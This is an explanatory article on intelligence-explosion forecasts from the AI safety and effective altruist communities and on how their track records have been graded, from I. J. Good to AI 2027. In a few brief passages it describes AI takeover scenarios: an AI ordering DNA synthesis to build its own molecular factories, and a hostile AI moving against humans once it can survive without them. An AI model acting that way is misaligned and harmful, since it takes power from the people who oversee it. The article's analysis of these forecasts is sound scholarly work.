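# Predictions of an intelligence explosion from the effective altruist and AI safety communities, and how their track records have been judged

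## The intelligence explosion and the people who forecast it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help even more, so that progress keeps accelerating and AI soon far surpasses human ability. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. Since the 1990s, people in the AI safety community, and in the effective altruist movement that developed alongside it, have published forecasts of when an intelligence explosion would begin, how fast it would go and what the rest of the world would notice. As of December 2026, the central forecast is unresolved, and several of its best-known proponents expect it to come true in 2027.

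### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, its successor could do the same, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

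Parts of this idea were older. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a history of it, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, for LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. Muehlhauser quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and traces Good's own version to 1959.

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He offered no evidence for this, though an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. Self-improvement accelerates if a little more effort produces much more intelligence, but it may not if each step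 takes much more effort than the last.

### When the loop explodes and when it fizzles

Suppose an AI system does all the research at a company and takes 12 months to make its first improvement to itself. Each new version does research twice as fast as the one before. How long each later improvement takes depends on how much harder it is to find than the last.

| Work each round needs, compared with the round before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
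|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | about 23 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.75 | about 158 months |

If difficulty stays constant, the sixth round takes about eleven days, and the total time never reaches 24 months, no matter how many rounds are added. Real systems would hit some physical limit, but by then they would have improved enormously. If difficulty doubles each round, the system gets twice as fast every year, which is impressive, steady growth but not an explosion. If difficulty triples, progress slows, and the ninth round alone takes more than 25 years. In this toy case, an explosion requires each round to add more speed than the next round adds difficulty.

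Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and for decades the best-known advocate of the idea, named the three possibilities an intelligence "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The argument for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. The argument for combustion, which Yudkowsky attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, is that clever people have long reinvested their discoveries, yet the world economy has grown only roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky himself argued for an explosion, on the grounds that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He added that humans have never been able to use their gains to get bigger or faster brains, whereas an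 AI could.

None of that evidence is about AI research itself. Yudkowsky knew this and called the size of the returns an open problem. More recent work tries to estimate those returns directly. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate even without more hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on their estimates and adds two unknowns, the size of the first speed-up once AI does the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

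Yudkowsky also borrowed an illustration from nuclear physics, though he warned that he was not arguing by analogy. In the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same figure, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A self-sustaining loop can therefore be fast or slow, depending heavily on the delays inside it. These delays are short for an AI that improves by rewriting its own software and long for one that must wait for new chip factories.

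### Date, speed and effects

Forecasters predict several separate things. A timeline predicts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A takeoff forecast describes how AI would go from roughly human level to far superhuman, and especially how long that would take. Other forecasts cover visible effects, such as changes in jobs and profits, scientific discoveries, political alarm and disasters. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) already separated such claims in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there was a good chance an explosion would follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

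A forecaster can easily be right about when AI will automate AI research and wrong about how soon superintelligence will follow. Suppose someone correctly names the year in which AI can first do all AI research, and expects superintelligence twelve months later. If each round of improvement is three times as hard as the last, the second forecast will be off by decades. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. None was, but that isn't evidence about whether such a machine, once built, will go on to design better ones.

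Forecasts also differ on how soon an intelligence explosion would affect the physical world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and shortly afterwards it has its own molecular factories. The effects take much longer in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. *Introducing AI 2027*, an accompanying 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the explosion in about 2027 or 2028. It has a hostile AI moving against humans in 2030 at the earliest, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists half a dozen dates that people mean by "timelines", including when AI gains some capability, when it has some physical impact, when human decisions stop mattering, and when AI openly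 takes over.

The date and the speed are partly linked, because AI can speed up research before it can do all of it. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long been associated with a gradual picture. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that he considered runaway self-improvement possible but thought a slow ramp-up, with AI becoming steadily more useful to AI researchers, was more likely. The predicted date depends on how much forecasters expect this early help to speed up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because Kokotajlo's group became less optimistic about such help when it rebuilt the model.

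### The forecasters

The earliest of these forecasters gathered around the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and around LessWrong, whose members often call themselves rationalists. "Singularity" was a loose word even then. Yudkowsky took care to separate the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy, which many people meant by it. This circle was also wary of dates. In its own introductory text the Singularity Institute stated that it did not know exactly when the explosion would occur and wanted to make its consequences good. Muehlhauser and Salamon refused to tell detailed stories about the future at all, since a story with many probable steps is improbable as a whole. (Ten steps at 90% each give about 35%, if they are independent.)

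Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, took up the subject in the 2010s. They brought funding and a preference for explicit numerical estimates. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for much of the research and employed its own forecasters, including Davidson and Ajeya Cotra.

Four organisations produce most of the material used in the current debate. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, writes scenarios and builds models of timelines and takeoff. METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, spending and test results. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of specialists for probabilities and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical,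 questions.

Many of these forecasters have close ties to one another. Cotra now works at METR and is married to Christiano, as the magazine Mother Jones noted in November 2026. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, did research at MIRI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work at them. Because these forecasters have read and argued with one another for years, agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers, though their connections don't make any of their forecasts wrong. Machine learning researchers as a wider group are less sure, but far from dismissive. In a 2023 survey of them by the AI Impacts project, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% gave at least even odds to an explosion, defined as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within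 five years because AI automates most research and development.

### What the forecasts measure

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario forecast, a dated story offered as a best guess about how events might go. Muehlhauser and Salamon had avoided this form, but Kokotajlo and colleagues chose it because they found vague claims frustrating and thought concrete ones would let people check years later who was right.

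The AI Futures Project states its numerical forecasts in terms of milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work, and superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The tests for the first two milestones depend on what a company would choose, but no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so somebody will have to judge whether AI has passed them.

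Other measures track present systems:

- The **time horizon** is METR's measure of how long a task a model can handle. Skilled people do a set of tasks and METR records how long they take; a model then tries the same tasks. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours. An 80% horizon demands more reliability and is shorter.
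- A **capability index**, such as Epoch's, combines many tests into one score, so that one can compare models that never sat the same tests. Its points have no natural unit.
- **Uplift** is the factor by which AI help multiplies the speed of a kind of work, such as coding.
- The **acceleration factor** is the present rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by an earlier rate.

People often confuse the last two. Suppose that engineers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding three times as fast. A week's work then takes half a week for everything else plus a sixth of a week for coding, or two thirds of a week in total, so an uplift of 3 in coding is an uplift of only 1.5 in the whole job. The company's progress speeds up even less if its experiments still have to wait for chips. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change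 than making employees 1.7 times as productive. An acceleration factor can also rise without help from AI, for instance when a company buys more computers.

A forecast date may be a modal or a median year, and the two can differ. The modal year for an event is the single most likely one, while the median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* appeared, but the team kept the scenario's original dates because 2027 was still his modal year and changing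 them would have been annoying.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it in this way and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded.

The table lists the main forecasts by date. The November 2026 forecasts followed METR's report that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

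| Forecaster | Date | Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, and with it an intelligence explosion, is more likely than not within the twentieth century. |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | There is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an explosion follows. |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | An AI able to reinvest in its own intelligence would improve far faster than humanity has; no date. |
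| Kokotajlo, as summarised by Kokotajlo and colleagues | August 2021 | AI models will reason in written steps, training runs will cost $100 million, and governments will restrict chip exports. |
| Christiano, as reported by Hastings-Woodhouse | March 2025 | A slow ramp-up is more likely than a runaway explosion. |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for human-level general AI, with medians somewhat later. |
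| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Full automation of coding will come three to five years later than the group's previous model implied. |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown; Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. |
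| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Progress is about to become very rapid, and AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. |

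## Establishing what the early forecasters claimed

Grading a forecast requires the forecaster's own words, their date, the confidence stated and any later retractions. People often judge the early forecasts of an intelligence explosion without checking these, because the short versions are easy to repeat. The originals are usually more hedged, and some contain several claims that need separate grades.

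### Good's four dates

Good made at least four forecasts, including one that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016) consulted the originals for an Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so about 1972 to 1989, if it comes within 100 years |
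| 1962 | A machine that people could educate and then ask to design a better one | 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1959 guess of 20 years applied only if somebody built the machine within a century, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. No such machine existed by 1989, so his timing was wrong, but the claim that somebody will build one within a hundred years stays open until 2059. Good also didn't say how sure he was that the true date would fall inside his range. The miss is unremarkable if he meant a range with a 50% chance of being right, but bad if he meant 95%.

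Good guessed at the date of the intelligence explosion, but he was close to certain that it would "clearly occur" once engineers had a good enough machine, which he thought would cost perhaps $100 million.

In 1962, when Good gave 1978 as his date, he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only the last million involved human forms. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more to build, and one that matched a baby Newton only slightly more than that. The argument doesn't establish how long the lizard-level machine would take to build, and Good introduced the 1978 date with the words "For what it is worth". Eight years later his central date was 1994, so his forecast had moved two years later for every year that passed.

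### Yudkowsky's early dates

The best-known collection of Yudkowsky's early forecasts was compiled by a critic, Ben Garfinkel. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay from the late 1990s in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed that Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, was then predicting it for about 2013. Yudkowsky considered deliberate misuse of the technology a "virtual certainty" and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. He argued that civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out, and his best guess was that one or the other was close.

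Garfinkel lists this as "near-term extinction from nanotech". The forecast gave a date for the arrival of nanotechnology, and that part failed. The extinction part was about what people would do with nanotechnology once they had it, and they still don't have it. As Garfinkel understands it, the belief was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.

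One commenter on Garfinkel's post thinks Yudkowsky first wrote the passage in 1996, at about 17, and perhaps updated it in 1999. The grade is the same either way, because 2010 has passed, but the year he wrote it matters to anyone who wants to excuse the forecast because of his age.

Garfinkel reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently thought his small team could develop an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". No such AI appeared in that period. A commenter who defends Yudkowsky notes that the same paragraph calls this "only a guess", and reads the range as expressing something like 70% confidence. If that reading is right, a good forecaster would miss about three times in ten, so this miss alone can't show overconfidence.

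Yudkowsky's circle was also optimistic about its methods. According to the 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language intended for the Singularity Institute's AI, the language would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other. By about 2005 Yudkowsky was writing that his latest theory of AI might let a project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel knows of nothing significant that anyone has since built on this work. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, replied that Flare was vaporware that almost nobody worked on, and that Yudkowsky's theoretical work was about making AI safe, a problem that remains unsolved. Gwern's defence applies better to the theory than to the staffing forecast, which was about who could build an AI and how.

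Yudkowsky later stopped giving dates. Another commenter quotes him as calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Not giving dates may be sensible for a thinker, but it means other people can't check his forecasts.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In the book version of the debate, Yudkowsky describes his picture as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines some deep new insights with published research and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. As Garfinkel reads it, AI would have little effect on the world before that point, and the team would need very little computing power.

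Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data, but he still expected dramatic change. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Christiano points to a 1998 essay in which Hanson guessed at future growth. Christiano takes it to imply a substantial chance that the economy would double in eight years, then in four, then in two, and some chance of a sudden jump to doubling every month.

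Garfinkel's main text describes an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky but leaves out the years of slower work that Yudkowsky expected at the beginning. Hanson raised the figure of twenty orders of magnitude of growth in a week, a factor of 10^20. According to that text, Yudkowsky suggested that this was at least plausible once the AI had nanotechnology. His actual reply, which Garfinkel gives in a footnote, was that the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process. He expected some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel is right that this is still an extreme forecast.

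Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were far too weak for so strong a conclusion. Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system, that a small change in architecture separates people from chimpanzees, and that the simple process of natural selection produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepted that the genome may limit the code a human-level AI needs to around ten million lines. Computing power could still be the main bottleneck, because a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to train.

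Informed readers disagree about who came out ahead:

- Garfinkel favours Hanson on the main question, because huge amounts of computing power and data have driven recent progress. He also notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.
- Gwern favours Yudkowsky, because programmers can write down the basic design of modern AI in a few dozen lines, and one general model now does the work of many specialised ones. Hanson had expected many separate systems.
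- Christiano thinks Hanson's dates for AI look bad but that events have fitted his views better on whether progress is gradual and whether many projects share in it.

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different claims. Yudkowsky was wrong that a small team could build advanced AI with little computing power, at least for the kind of AI built so far, but he was closer than Hanson on how general and simple the design would be. It remains unclear whether one project can suddenly leave all the others behind. A large company with vast data centres might do so, even though no small team has. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not agree on a test that could settle the matter. Christiano remarks that neither "got at all concrete", whereas he and Yudkowsky later bet on an AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad.

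### What *Superintelligence* committed to

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more readers than the debate, and many took it as the best statement of the case for worrying about AI. According to Garfinkel, the book begins with the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Two chapters then cover a possible fast takeoff and the idea that it could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Bostrom discusses the goals such an AI might have only after these chapters.

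The argument is largely conditional. If takeoff is fast, one project may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Garfinkel was looking for overconfident forecasts, but he cites no failed date from the book. He objects to how much weight Yudkowsky and Bostrom put on a fast takeoff before anyone had answered the arguments for a slow one.

Whether the case required a fast takeoff depends on what counts as fast. The defender of Yudkowsky who discussed the 2001 range first denied that it did, then agreed that a takeoff lasting between about a week and ten years was a core premise. He believes Yudkowsky expected something closer to a week than a year. A takeoff of a week and one of up to ten years may support the same worry, but they are very different predictions. If AI takes four years to go from human level to far beyond it, only the broader forecast is correct.

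Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claims should also be judged separately. Gwern described Bostrom's book as Yudkowsky's ideas "with the serial numbers filed off". Another commenter replied with a December 1998 mailing-list message in which Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent AI need not have any motive to act morally. That became one of the book's central ideas.

### Garfinkel's list and the replies to it

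Garfinkel published his post in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserve no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time, though he did not ask readers to ignore Yudkowsky. He gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

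| Example | Garfinkel's own view of it | A reply from the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | Fairly clear-cut miss | Yudkowsky was 20 or younger |
| Superhuman AI from his own team, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Fairly clear-cut miss | He called it a guess and has disowned that period |
| Sudden AI progress in one place, with little computing power | Somewhat disputable, but very likely wrong | Sudden progress is still likely |
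| Treating the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | Somewhat disputable | The basic arguments hold |
| Relying on "coherence arguments", which infer from theorems about rational choice how advanced AI will behave | Somewhat disputable | Critics misunderstood how he used them |
| Not acknowledging the earlier misses | Follows from the rest | He has repeatedly disowned his early views |

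Only the first three are forecasts of events. The next two are judgments about the quality of arguments, and a reader who finds those arguments convincing won't see the judgments as mistaken. Garfinkel later wrote that he would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or leave it out.

He put the most effort into defending the nanotechnology example. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's current view, since both are confident and unusual forecasts that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about it and organised his working life around it.

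The reply that Yudkowsky was young at the time is partly right. A commenter compared the essay to a school essay and listed some of his own teenage beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age found an organisation to prevent the disaster they foresee. He is right that Yudkowsky took the forecast seriously, but most people's judgment improves after 20, so a wrong forecast at that age is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky in his forties than a recent one would be. Youth can't excuse what he claimed in the debate with Hanson, though, because he was nearly 30 by then.

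Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early work does not change the grades. One commenter argued that a bad prediction stays on a person's record even if they later disown the opinion. Another countered that someone who visibly learns from mistakes is less likely to repeat them. Garfinkel agreed that this was the right test but doubted that Yudkowsky had passed it. In the disavowals Garfinkel had found, Yudkowsky mainly discussed how long he took to see that AI could be dangerous, and said little about how he got his dates wrong. The commenter replied with a passage that he read as Yudkowsky admitting he had known nothing about cognitive biases or assigning probabilities, though he granted that the passage was obscure. The disavowal covers only work from before about 2002 or 2003, so it does not apply to the 2005 hopes for a tiny team or to anything in the 2008 debate.

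The complaint about selection is the strongest of the three. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of failures alone, because six misses could come from ten forecasts or two hundred. Garfinkel largely conceded the point. He had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In his later reflections, he said he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record from reading old papers and mailing lists, then written down the first examples that came to mind. He also granted that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported".

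The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that Yudkowsky has made bold technological forecasts that failed, with at least two clear examples. Even some of Garfinkel's critics accept that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, including the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who thought Garfinkel's post went much too far. Ngo objected that people with cleaner records usually have them because they never made a big claim. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. That is a good answer for readers who want to know how likely a disaster is, but it doesn't help much in deciding which dangers to study.

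### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

One way to avoid selective examples is to collect every forecast one can find. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had compiled by searching the literature. The database held 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

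To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he left the date unchanged because the list contained about as many of one kind as the other.

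Such rules are hard to avoid, but they discard a lot of detail. Applied strictly, the midpoint rule turns Yudkowsky's "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" into 2012, at least two years later than either date he favoured. Armstrong also had to decide whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Good's 1965 forecast would be dated 2000 if read as a deadline, but 1982 if read as a range.

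Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data, because experts do well when they get quick feedback, and nobody gets any on the date of a machine that has never existed. They also distinguished "grind", known work whose length a project manager can estimate, from "insight", such as the proof of a famous conjecture, which mathematicians rarely try to date. Many forecasters had extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. This treats AI as pure grind, but they had not shown that it needs no new insight.

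The dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between two forecasters were common. About a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That is a real cluster, but Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence that "AI is always twenty years away" weak. They found no support for another popular theory, the Maes–Garreau law, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

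Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, a comparison of expert and non-expert forecasts, should no longer be cited. They counted 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 others in the range of 16 to 25 years, and the graphs for the two groups looked almost the same. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison came from a misreading of the spreadsheet, which did not sort people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The scatter and the cluster in the combined figures don't depend on those labels.

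Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 forecasts had already failed, and that these looked much like the rest. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the same errors. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because only forecasts with short timelines had had time to fail. By 2012, a 1970 forecast of AI in 20 years had failed, but one of AI in 60 years still had 18 years to run.

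### Whether early optimism was typical

The people in such a database are not a fair sample of those who had opinions about AI. Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, examined a collection of 65 forecasts that contractors had compiled with MIRI, apparently derived from the one Armstrong and Sotala used. About 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists, including Yudkowsky, who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He counts 29 others, but 19 would match his total and percentage.) He also found that the compilers had often worked without the original texts, and that secondary accounts of old forecasts were often wrong.

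The most famous example is a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which Armstrong and Sotala cite as a claim that AI was just around the corner. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky's own published forecast, from 1967, was also wrong but far less absurd. He predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

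Muehlhauser makes a similar case for Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. This is a weaker defence than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon was explaining which jobs would be worth automating and still claimed that machines would be technically able to do them all.

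Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. The hype did not recur in the same form. He thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The record therefore gives little support to the idea that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade and failed every time.

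Most specialists did not share the optimism, even at its height. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a public discussion in 1961, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his cautious picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had begun by saying he was no expert on the subject, replied that he was not at all converted. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish one. If he is right, a collection of published forecasts will make the field look more optimistic than it was.

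## Splitting a written scenario into claims that can be graded

Most of the early forecasts can be reduced to a sentence and a date. In the 2020s some forecasters began to publish much longer documents that mix dozens of claims about technology, money and politics in ordinary prose. Two of these are now old enough to grade. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that extends trend lines to 2027 and beyond.

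To grade a written scenario, someone has to split it into claims, decide what would make each one true, grade them and add up the results. Two honest graders can reach very different totals because every step involves choices, which graders usually make after they know what happened.

### Choices that change the total

Kokotajlo wrote in his chapter on 2023 that the biggest AI models would have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a whole year to train and use up a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output. That sentence contains at least four claims. Suppose a forecaster gets each such claim right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A grader who marks each claim separately will report a score of 80%, while a grader who marks whole sentences, and requires all four claims in each to be right, will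 report 41%. Both methods are defensible, but their scores aren't comparable.

Many claims also lack an agreed test. For 2022, Kokotajlo wrote "The hype is building", and for 2023 he wrote that AI companies' revenue would repay training costs "within a year or so". A grader has to decide how to measure hype, and whether to subtract the cost of running the models from revenue. The 2023 claim is easy to meet if the grader counts only revenue, as Kokotajlo's wording does, and much harder if the grader counts profit.

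Dates in a scenario can also be ambiguous. Kokotajlo's chapter on 2024 has the United States and China in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. Astral Codex Ten counts this as an error of timing, because the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. But read literally, the sentence describes 2024, when controls were in force, so a lenient grader could mark it right. His forecast about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, is less ambiguous, because he presented expert-level play by an AI as a new milestone of 2025, and it came in late 2022.

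Both events happened earlier than in the story. A strict rule that marks every wrong date as a failure would score them the same as events that never happened. But the two outcomes are opposite evidence on the question most readers care about, whether Kokotajlo expects AI to progress faster than it does.

Graders must also decide whether an easy claim should count as much as a surprising one. Arb, a research group that graded the predictions of past futurists, scored each claim 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means the claim was already generally known, and 5 means there was no trend to go on. Arb then multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score of up to 10.

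If one forecaster makes ten commonplace claims and gets all of them right, and another makes ten wild claims and gets four right, the first has the higher average score for correctness (2 to 0.8) and the second has the higher average for smartness (4 to 2). A weakness of the smartness scale is that a wrong claim scores zero no matter how wild it was. A forecaster with an average of 2 can therefore raise it by adding wild claims, provided that more than one in five of them is right.

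### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the chapter on 2022 first, then assumed that it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on. These were his main technical and commercial claims:

| Chapter | Claims |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Several large companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also handle images. People pay for chatbots because they are fun, though the chatbots are erratic. Programmers begin to chain prompts together into "bureaucracies". |
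| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters. Revenue repays training costs within a year or so. Money pours into start-ups, most of whose products don't work yet. |
| 2024 | Nobody trains anything substantially bigger, and the largest training run uses about 5×10^25 calculations. The chip shortage eases. Excitement fades. |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. Companies stop trying to make models bigger and make them run longer before they answer. |
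| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. A new chip shortage begins. |

He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story, but he gave no probabilities. If he gets half his claims right, readers can't tell from the text whether that is better or worse than he expected.

Kokotajlo also challenged anyone who later held the errors against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is partly fair, since vague forecasters avoid errors by saying little. But it doesn't establish how much of the scenario a well-informed person would have expected anyway, and Kokotajlo took some of it from other people. In the text, he credits his figures on falling training costs mainly to Cotra's forecast, with some adjustments of his own.

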